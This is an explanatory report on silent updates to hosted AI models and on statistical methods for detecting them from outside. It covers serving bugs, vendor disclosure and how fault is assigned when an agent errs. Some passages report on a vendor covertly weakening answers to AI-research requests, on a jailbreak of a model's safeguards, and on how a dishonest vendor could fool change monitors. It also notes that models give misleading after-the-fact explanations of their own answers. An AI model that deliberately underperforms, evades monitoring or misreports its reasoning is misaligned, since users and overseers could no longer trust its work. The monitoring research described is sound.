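The best-known attempt to measure such changes is an older paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, no better than chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March, GPT-4 followed an instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. By June its answers averaged four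 characters, and it called almost every number composite. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits also fell, from 52% to 10%, a drop that Chishti and colleagues cite as evidence of drift.

Part of the fall in the code results came from formatting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the June version had started adding text around its code. The researchers had counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the first version of the study for testing only prime numbers. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that all of them were mostly guessing, with GPT-4 nearly always guessing "prime" in March and "composite" in June.

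The figures above come from a revised version of the study that includes 500 composite numbers, and the fall is still large. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors. In the revised study's range, however, more than half of all composites are even, and the March version of GPT-4 could recognise an even number. Either way, GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal, but the results do not show that it had become less capable. The change is still a problem for a company whose software expects only code and now receives code with introductory text.

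The study is weaker evidence of silent change than later citations suggest. OpenAI offered both snapshots at the same time, so a customer who had chosen the March snapshot would have seen no change until OpenAI withdrew it.

### Faults in the serving software

Answers can get worse while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude models in August and September 2025.

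On 5 August, Anthropic's router began mistakenly sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The router also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The problem affected a much smaller share of requests made through other companies' clouds, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock.

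A separate mistake on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious errors appeared in code.

The remaining bug involved numerical precision. Some of Anthropic's chips did part of the calculation with 16-bit numbers and part with 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the software that finds the most probable tokens, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

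Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent writing an order number has less chance to recover. If the software discards the most probable digit, the agent writes a different one, and the proposal may refer to another customer's order. The clerk would see a valid order number and an ordinary amount.

Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The bugs were accidental, but Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update does not exclude accidental changes.

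Companies that run models for customers also deliberately choose different levels of numerical precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. It ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while a competitor, Groq, offered the same weights without disclosing the precision.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse without changing the model behind it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three decisions about the product.

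On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. A message in the product explained the change, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent went on proposing and taking actions with less and less record of why it had chosen them. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and described it as a corner case. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 sessions open that had been idle for more than an hour, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new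 ones.

On 16 April Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Such a limit also gives an approver less to read before deciding, because an agent often explains what it is about to do in the text between tool calls.

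Anthropic said the changes did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The model weights had not changed either, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. An integrator's refund agent built on the API would therefore have behaved as before, while a company that had bought Claude Code got all three changes.

InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, in which the agent shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but lower effort and lost reasoning would probably lead the agent to do less research before editing.

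### Weaker answers from Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests that its classifiers flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Users would see a notice each time, and Anthropic expected the switch to occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's own apps, the rest of the conversation then stayed on Opus unless the user switched back, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research. A single flagged message could therefore change which model prepared later proposals in the same conversation.

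Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI differently. Fable 5 answered them itself, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and had estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

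The next day Anthropic agreed to make these limits visible as well. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

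The hidden limits had been there since launch, so they were not strictly an update, and the safety document disclosed that they existed. But nobody could tell which answers they had weakened. Unlike a refusal, a deliberately weakened proposal doesn't alert the approver, because it looks like the model's best work.

Anthropic continued to adjust the visible classifiers. It had suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, and it added a classifier when it restored the model on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then the weaker model was the newer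 Opus 5. A question about a lab result might therefore have gone to Opus on 6 August and to Fable on 8 August, even though the customer asked for Fable 5 both times. Anthropic announced and dated these changes, but a customer would have had to read its posts to know about them.

### What a fixed model name fixes

A customer who uses an alias gets new weights whenever the vendor points the alias to a new model. DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. An older edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases usually moved within a week of a new release, and recommended naming a specific version in production.

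The same alias can also refer to different models depending on the provider. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists "opus" in Claude Code as Opus 5.5 for customers of Anthropic's own API but as Opus 4.6 for customers of Microsoft Foundry. Claude Code has also switched some users from a fixed model name to an alias without being asked. Version 2.1.257 replaced "claude-fable-5" with "fable", which normally selects Fable 5.1, in the personal settings of users connected directly to Anthropic. The program displays "(auto-updated)" once, at startup, and does not change settings that a company manages centrally.

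A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's API, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a snapshot. But "claude-sonnet-4-6" is also a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer undated names move to the latest version.

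Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a snapshot, but the promise does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks tokens. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an update to this surrounding infrastructure. Choosing a snapshot would have made no difference in most of the incidents above.

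| Incident | What changed | Would choosing a snapshot have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Weights | Yes, while OpenAI still offered the March snapshot |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Weights, then the system prompt | Largely, if ChatGPT had offered users that choice |
| Claude models, August and September 2025 | Routing and serving software | No |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Reasoning effort, stored reasoning and system prompt | No |
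| Fable 5, June to August 2026 | Safety classifiers and the substitute model | No |

### How much vendors disclose

Customers therefore depend heavily on what vendors tell them. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a Silent Updates Scorecard covering nine vendors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions include whether a vendor explains which models its aliases point to, describes changes in behaviour and gives notice before retiring a model. One rater answered them using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. The rater also used archived web pages to check what vendors had published up to a year earlier.

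The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the lowest score, 8, and OpenAI the highest, 23, although Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

All nine vendors put a version or date in their model names, and eight kept a public changelog. The changelogs covered new models and prices better than changes to models customers were already using. Only two vendors published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. None of the seven vendors with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was running, so a retailer that tried an agent's model there could not know whether it had tested the right one.

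No vendor let outsiders verify that it was serving the model it had evaluated for safety. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document does not connect that snapshot to either model. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, but customers still had to trust that the same version was answering them. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, offers a stronger guarantee. It labels each version with a code computed from the version's contents, so customers can later check that they are getting an identical copy.

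Contracts make outside checks harder. Six of the nine vendors had terms that ban or discourage benchmarking. Cohere, which did very well on disclosure, banned it explicitly. The other five banned building competing products, in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

The Scorecard has several limits. No co-author scored the vendors a second time; one only checked whether the evidence supported the first scores. The paper says in one place that four vendors document changes in behaviour, and in another that three do. It also lists "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an alias, although Anthropic documents it as a snapshot and the paper later says so. None of this affects the finding that no vendor allowed verification, and the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples to that finding. But the Scorecard measures what vendors publish, so a low score does not mean that a vendor changes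 its models often or secretly.

### Why vendors change models in place

Security is the best reason for a vendor not to wait for customers to accept a change. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by adding a classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. If customers had been able to keep the old safeguards, attackers could have done the same and used the method.

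Vendors also need to withdraw a model that is harming people. When OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o, it was concerned partly about users who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. If each user had chosen when to switch, those most attached to the flattering version would have kept using it.

Cost and speed are more contentious reasons. Anthropic said it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort to reduce delays and help users stay within their usage limits. It also said it deleted old reasoning to make idle sessions resume faster. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that "latency" was a convenient excuse for saving money. The two motives are hard to separate because less computation usually makes an answer both faster and cheaper.

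Old versions are also a burden to keep running because each one needs servers and continued testing. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and has to check infrastructure changes on all of them, so keeping five versions available could mean checking 15 combinations of version and chip. OpenAI gives customers notice before it shuts down a model, and some may be able to keep using it longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

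Most of these reasons for changing a model quickly still allow the vendor to publish a dated notice the same day. A notice about a security fix need not explain how to defeat the fix. Anthropic had an argument for keeping Fable 5's limits hidden, but it abandoned the policy within a day. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, and Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain its product decisions to developers. But the refund clerk would hear of a change only if someone at the integrator read the announcement, recognised that it might affect refunds and told the retailer.

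## Detecting an undisclosed model change from outside

If the vendor announces nothing, the integrator can first check any version label the vendor returns with each answer, but these labels are a poor guide. OpenAI's older API returns a code called a system fingerprint, and a change in the code is supposed to mean that the underlying system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same request to six OpenAI model names. Every name returned at least 37 different codes, and one dated snapshot of GPT-4o returned 129. If the code changes that often, a new one gives the integrator very little information, so the integrator has to examine the answers.

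### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's answers to the same question vary even when the model hasn't changed, because the serving software usually picks tokens partly at random and other customers' requests on the same server can slightly alter the calculation. One unusual answer therefore doesn't prove that the vendor changed the model. A statistical test can compare two sets of answers, collected at different times, to assess whether they come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer was equally likely both times.

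Most of the methods answer it with a permutation test:

1. Calculate one number, the test statistic, that measures how far apart the two sets are.
2. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets and calculate the number again.
3. Repeat this many times, often 1,000.
4. Count how often a random deal produced a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

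If the model has not changed, dividing its outputs into "before" and "after" is equivalent to dividing them at random. A p-value below 5% is usually taken as a sign of a change, but an unchanged model will also fall below 5% in one test out of 20. A company that tested every hour would get about 440 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

The methods differ mainly in what they measure. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores texts for features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. All the methods need answers collected before the change. An integrator that starts collecting them only after the clerk notices a problem has nothing to compare the new answers with, unless the vendor still offers the old version.

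### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare passages of text. They asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and stopped each answer at 50 tokens. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines the average similarities, S, of pairs of answers:

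MMD = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

If the model has not changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. Suppose a prompt asks for one word, and the old answers are "yes", "yes" and "no", while the new ones are all "no". A third of the old pairs match, all the new pairs match, and a third of the mixed pairs match. The MMD is the sum of the first two shares minus twice the third, so it is 1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 2/3.

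In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected about three in four changes. The changes were watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made, and reductions in numerical precision.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company. These covered four of Meta's Llama models, served by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so the researchers could run the original models for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave measurably different answers from the originals. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from Meta's original about as much as an entirely different model would. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but he states that the company did not see the research before publication.

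### Log-probability tracking

Text shows only which token the software picked. Some vendors will also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its leading candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat the request. They average each candidate's log probability before and after a possible change. The test statistic is the average gap between the old averages, a, and the new ones, b, over all n candidates:

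S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

If three candidates move from −0.5, −1.2 and −2.4 to −0.6, −1.0 and −2.7, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S is 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether 0.2 is larger than normal fluctuation.

A meaningless prompt works because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its answer to almost any prompt. The method could detect a single step of extra training on one conversation. Its main limitation is that it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

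### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get similar sensitivity from ordinary text. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to its minimum, usually zero. The software then always picks the most probable token. For most prompts the answer never varies, even after a small change to the model. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation determine which one is picked, and both appear over repeated requests. The researchers call such a prompt a border input. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

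To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects only three answers per prompt. The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share of the answers. If two tokens used to appear equally often and one now appears every time, the distance is 0.5.

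One border input would not be enough, because even if its two tokens are still exactly tied, three answers in a row will be identical a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token.

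| Method | What the vendor must provide | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Score on subtle changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary text | $146, or $67 at zero temperature | 0.67, or 0.88 at zero temperature |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Ordinary text with a visible first token, and control of temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

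The score is the chance that a changed model looks more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These figures come from the two papers by Chauvin's group, which designed the cheaper methods and the benchmark. The tests used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the difference in cost is so large that it probably holds in practice. The cheaper methods cost less because they ask for a handful of single tokens instead of hundreds of passages.

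### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Single tokens cost so little that Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared the latest 24 responses from each endpoint with the 24 before them. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

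Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. But most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models, and those companies averaged about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, including the GPT-4o snapshot that returned 129 different system fingerprints the following spring. The code may therefore change often while the answers stay much the same.

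The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a change, so the 37 remain suspected. Because the rule was so strict, random fluctuation is unlikely to explain most of them, but the rule probably also missed smaller changes.

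In a smaller trial of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is confirmed by an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

Providers can make such monitoring harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which makes a one-token check more expensive. The restrictions on benchmarking that Abraham and Bucknall found in vendors' terms may also discourage monitoring.

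### Why a detected change may be harmless

None of these tests shows whether a change made the model better or worse. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably superficial, because the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

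A change in behavior may come from the hardware rather than the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

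A new system prompt can also look like a new model. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to unchanged models, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time. Their own test, which offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records which it picks, had a false-alarm rate of 7%. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 answers to five simple multiple-choice questions and costs under five cents. The paper also found that changed settings alone could trigger an alarm. A customer checking whether a reseller is supplying the right model wants to ignore such changes, but the retailer wants to detect them because a new system prompt can cause refund errors as easily as new weights can.

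Harmful changes can also escape detection. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected so few requests that a monitor sending one an hour would have encountered it about once every five days. A test prompt containing only the letter "x" would not trigger a safety classifier that reacts to cleaning chemicals. A dishonest vendor could recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that vendors could instead run models on secure hardware that signs a record of the exact weights and settings used for each answer, but customers would need the vendor's cooperation.

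### Testing the deployer's own task

To learn whether a change matters for refunds, the retailer has to test refunds. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, proposes measuring how often two versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome, such as pay, refuse or pass to a manager. If the outcome changes for 20 of 500 saved requests, D is 4%. Someone should inspect those 20 changes, some of which may be improvements. But D would not include the laptop refund that went to the wrong customer if the old version had paid the right one, because the outcome is "pay" both times. The retailer also needs labelled cases, for which someone has already established the right payee and amount.

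In April 2026 Chishti and colleagues proposed a way for deployers to test updates before adopting them. The deployer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every output correctly and produce no security violations. The deployer groups its test cases by type of risk and runs each case several times. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with the contract and holds back the update if any group falls short.

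Testing by group can reveal serious failures that an average hides. If 2% of the retailer's test cases involve customers with the same surname and a new version gets them all wrong, the overall error rate rises by only about two percentage points. *CASPER* (2026), which develops an automated way to choose such groups, makes the same criticism of overall scores.

The evidence for the proposal is preliminary. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran them three to five times each on seven Claude models. Formatting got worse in some newer models, while database and login code stayed stable. One database function passed every test on Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they took as a possible sign of a silent change. But they found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure may have been chance. They chose their pass marks by intuition, and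 small tests cannot support strict pass marks. A model that gets 25 out of 25 cases right could still be wrong about 11% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

A gate can hold back an update only if the deployer can stay on the old version. With a snapshot, the retailer can keep using the old model while it tests the new one, until the vendor retires the old one. If the vendor changes the model in place, customers are already dealing with the new version when testing begins, and the retailer can only restrict or stop its use of the agent. Chishti and colleagues suggest rewriting the prompt, revising the workflow, or switching to a fallback, then testing again. A fallback from another vendor must be tested beforehand and may also change without notice. Returning the work to people is safer but slow, because a clerk who has 96 seconds to review each refund could not prepare 300 a day from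 scratch.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the provider or the model version changes, but a silent update gives the deployer no signal to do so. A sensible arrangement is for the integrator to run a lightweight check every hour and for the retailer to run the labelled cases when that check raises an alarm. The retailer should also run the cases on a schedule, because the lightweight check misses some changes.

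### Detecting the change in the refund agent

The vendor's overnight update raised the share of wrong proposals from 1% to 4%. The number of labelled cases needed to detect this, for each version, is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The error rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.01 and 0.04. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a test for a rise only, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The required sample size is 6.18 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 330 cases per version. The old version would get about three of them wrong and the new one about 13. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 1,800 cases per version.

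The retailer can use the same 330 cases for both versions, so it has to label them only once, which takes 55 hours at ten minutes each. The cost of running them depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, but the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. At those prices, 330 runs could cost from $10 to about $5,000. The paper also recommends allowing a verdict of "inconclusive" alongside pass and fail, which would suit a result such as six errors in 330.

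Counting the clerk's rejections can reveal the update without extra checks. If the clerk catches 60% of wrong proposals and rejects nothing else, the update raises average rejections from 1.8 to 7.2 a day. A manager who investigated whenever the daily count reached seven would have a false alarm about once every 390 working days. The manager would have a 58% chance of noticing the update on its first day and an 82% chance by the end of the second. On average, the clerk would have approved about eight wrong refunds by the end of the day of the alarm.

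Lowering the threshold to five would raise the chance of noticing a change on the first day to 84%, but would cause a false alarm about every 27 working days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem in monitoring a stream of results.

The signal is weaker if the clerk also rejects sound proposals. Rejecting 1% of them adds about three rejections a day. To keep false alarms almost as rare, the manager would have to raise the threshold to 12, and the chance of noticing the update on the first day would fall to about 31%. An inattentive clerk is a bigger problem. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, rejections would rise only from 0.4 to 1.6 a day, which a manager could easily overlook.

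Rejections can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new returns policy, a wave of fraudulent claims or a more careful clerk. Rerunning the labelled cases helps distinguish these causes from a model change. If the agent still gets about 1% of them wrong, the cause is probably in the incoming requests or the review, though those cases may not cover the kind of refund that went wrong.

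## Assigning fault when the model changed before the harm

Suppose the labelled cases confirm that the vendor's overnight update made the refund agent worse. Three days later, the agent proposes sending the refund for a €300 coat to the wrong customer, and the clerk approves it. The retailer can show that errors rose, but not yet that the update caused this one, because the old version also made mistakes and the clerk missed some of them.

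Fault is hard to assign because the old version may no longer exist, the model's answers vary by chance, the clerk learned to trust the agent before it changed, and the vendor holds most of the relevant records.

### Replaying the decision

The obvious test is to give the old version the same request and see whether it pays the right person. An investigator needs everything the agent read, including the customer's message, the order and the integrator's instructions, as they stood on the day. The saved state of the run may contain most of this. The investigator also needs the old weights and the software that ran them. If the vendor still offers the old snapshot, the integrator can approximate the test. If the vendor changed the model in place, only the vendor can run the old version, and only if it kept a copy.

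An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. According to an opinion article published by Observer in August 2026, a model asked why it said something produces a plausible explanation afterwards, which may misrepresent what drove the answer. If the vendor has updated the model since the mistake, the investigator would also be questioning a different model from the one that made it.

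Even a perfect replay yields only a probability, because the serving software picks tokens partly at random. Suppose the investigator runs the coat refund 100 times on each version. The old version pays the wrong customer twice and the new one 40 times. The old version could have made this mistake, but the new one was 20 times as likely to. If the investigator had run each version only once, both would most likely have paid the right customer, and the investigator might have concluded that the update was harmless.

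### Trust formed on the old version

Reviewers learn from experience where a system tends to fail, and they check there. An update that improves the system can still make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it on those patients.

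In a game designed to test this, online workers decided whether objects such as blue squares were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also use a tool that always gave the right answer but earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted all its advice would break even. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

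Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers who got this update did better than those who kept the less accurate Marvin if the new version failed only on objects the old one had also got wrong. They did worse if it failed on new kinds of object, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

Marvin's players saw the result of every decision immediately. The refund clerk rarely learns that an approved refund was wrong, so the clerk would probably take much longer to adjust. The update to the clerk's agent also made it less accurate, which none of the updates in the game did.

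Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained simple prediction models on more data, performance improved, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The measure is less useful for a system that is nearly always right. If the refund update kept the three old errors a day and added nine, its score would be 288 out of 297, or 97%, even though the number of errors had quadrupled.

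A developer can train a new version to avoid new errors, but usually has to give up some accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted updates to individual users, which improved this trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. A vendor that serves one model to thousands of companies could hardly do this for every clerk at those companies.

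Later research suggests that people tend to assume an update has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They then judged whether the updated agent was better, having been told that updates could make it worse. They judged more accurately when they watched both versions side by side in a situation chosen to show the largest difference between them. Their own corrections had prompted each update, which may have made them more optimistic than a clerk would be. Still, the clerk would probably learn more from a few refunds that the two versions handle differently than from a changelog entry.

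In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. A clerk who sees the agent treat two similar claims differently cannot tell whether the agent has improved or got worse. Hatherley considers "update cards" that list what changed, but doubts they would explain why individual decisions differ, and thinks they could overload people if updates are frequent.

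After a silent update, the clerk does not know there is anything to relearn. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that a good record can also raise expectations for later tasks that differ substantially from the earlier ones. The clerk therefore trusts the agent most in the days just after the update, before the changed agent has earned that trust.

### Records in several hands

The retailer has the agent's proposals and the record of the clerk's clicks. The integrator has its own code and instructions. Only the vendor knows which weights, routing and safety classifiers handled the coat refund.

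The Observer article describes a hypothetical wrong prescription that passes through the systems of a doctor, a pharmacy and a delivery company. Each party keeps a log that clears it of blame, and no log records what one system handed to the next. A similar gap exists between the integrator's request and the vendor's answer.

The vendor may not have an explanation either. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, write that developers revise leading models without advance schedules and only weakly understand the resulting abilities and limitations. A vendor's records might show when it changed the model but not why the new version confuses customers.

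### The chance that the update caused an error

The clerk let through 1.2 wrong refunds a day before the update and now lets through 4.8. If nothing else changed, the update accounts for 3.6 of the 4.8, so any given error has a 75% chance of being due to it.

Courts know this reasoning from cases about drugs and toxic dust, where it is called the "doubling of risk" argument. Civil courts usually decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which means asking what is more likely than not. If an event more than doubles the risk of a harm, more than half of the harms that follow would not have happened without it. RR, the relative risk, is the new risk divided by the old, and PC is the probability that the event caused a particular harm:

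PC ≥ 1 − 1/RR

For the update, RR is 4.8 / 1.2 = 4, so PC is at least 75%.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) explain in *The Probability of Causation* why the formula gives only a minimum. In their example, 30% of people with a headache recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. We can say only that the chance that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

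The 75% for the refund update is exact only if the update fixed none of the agent's old errors. If it fixed half of them, only 0.6 of the 4.8 would have happened anyway, and the figure rises to 87.5%. If it fixed them all, the update caused every later error. These figures also hold only if the customers and their requests did not change at the same time, and if the clerk misses old and new kinds of error equally often.

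Details of the case can change the figure considerably. Say the clerk still lets through 0.3 surname mix-ups a day, while all other missed errors have risen from 0.9 to 4.5. If the coat refund was a surname mix-up, there is no reason in these figures to blame the update. If it was any other kind of error, the chance that the update is to blame is at least 80%. A replay measures the risk for this particular request. If the old model made two wrong payments in 100 runs and the new one made 40, the chance would be at least 95%.

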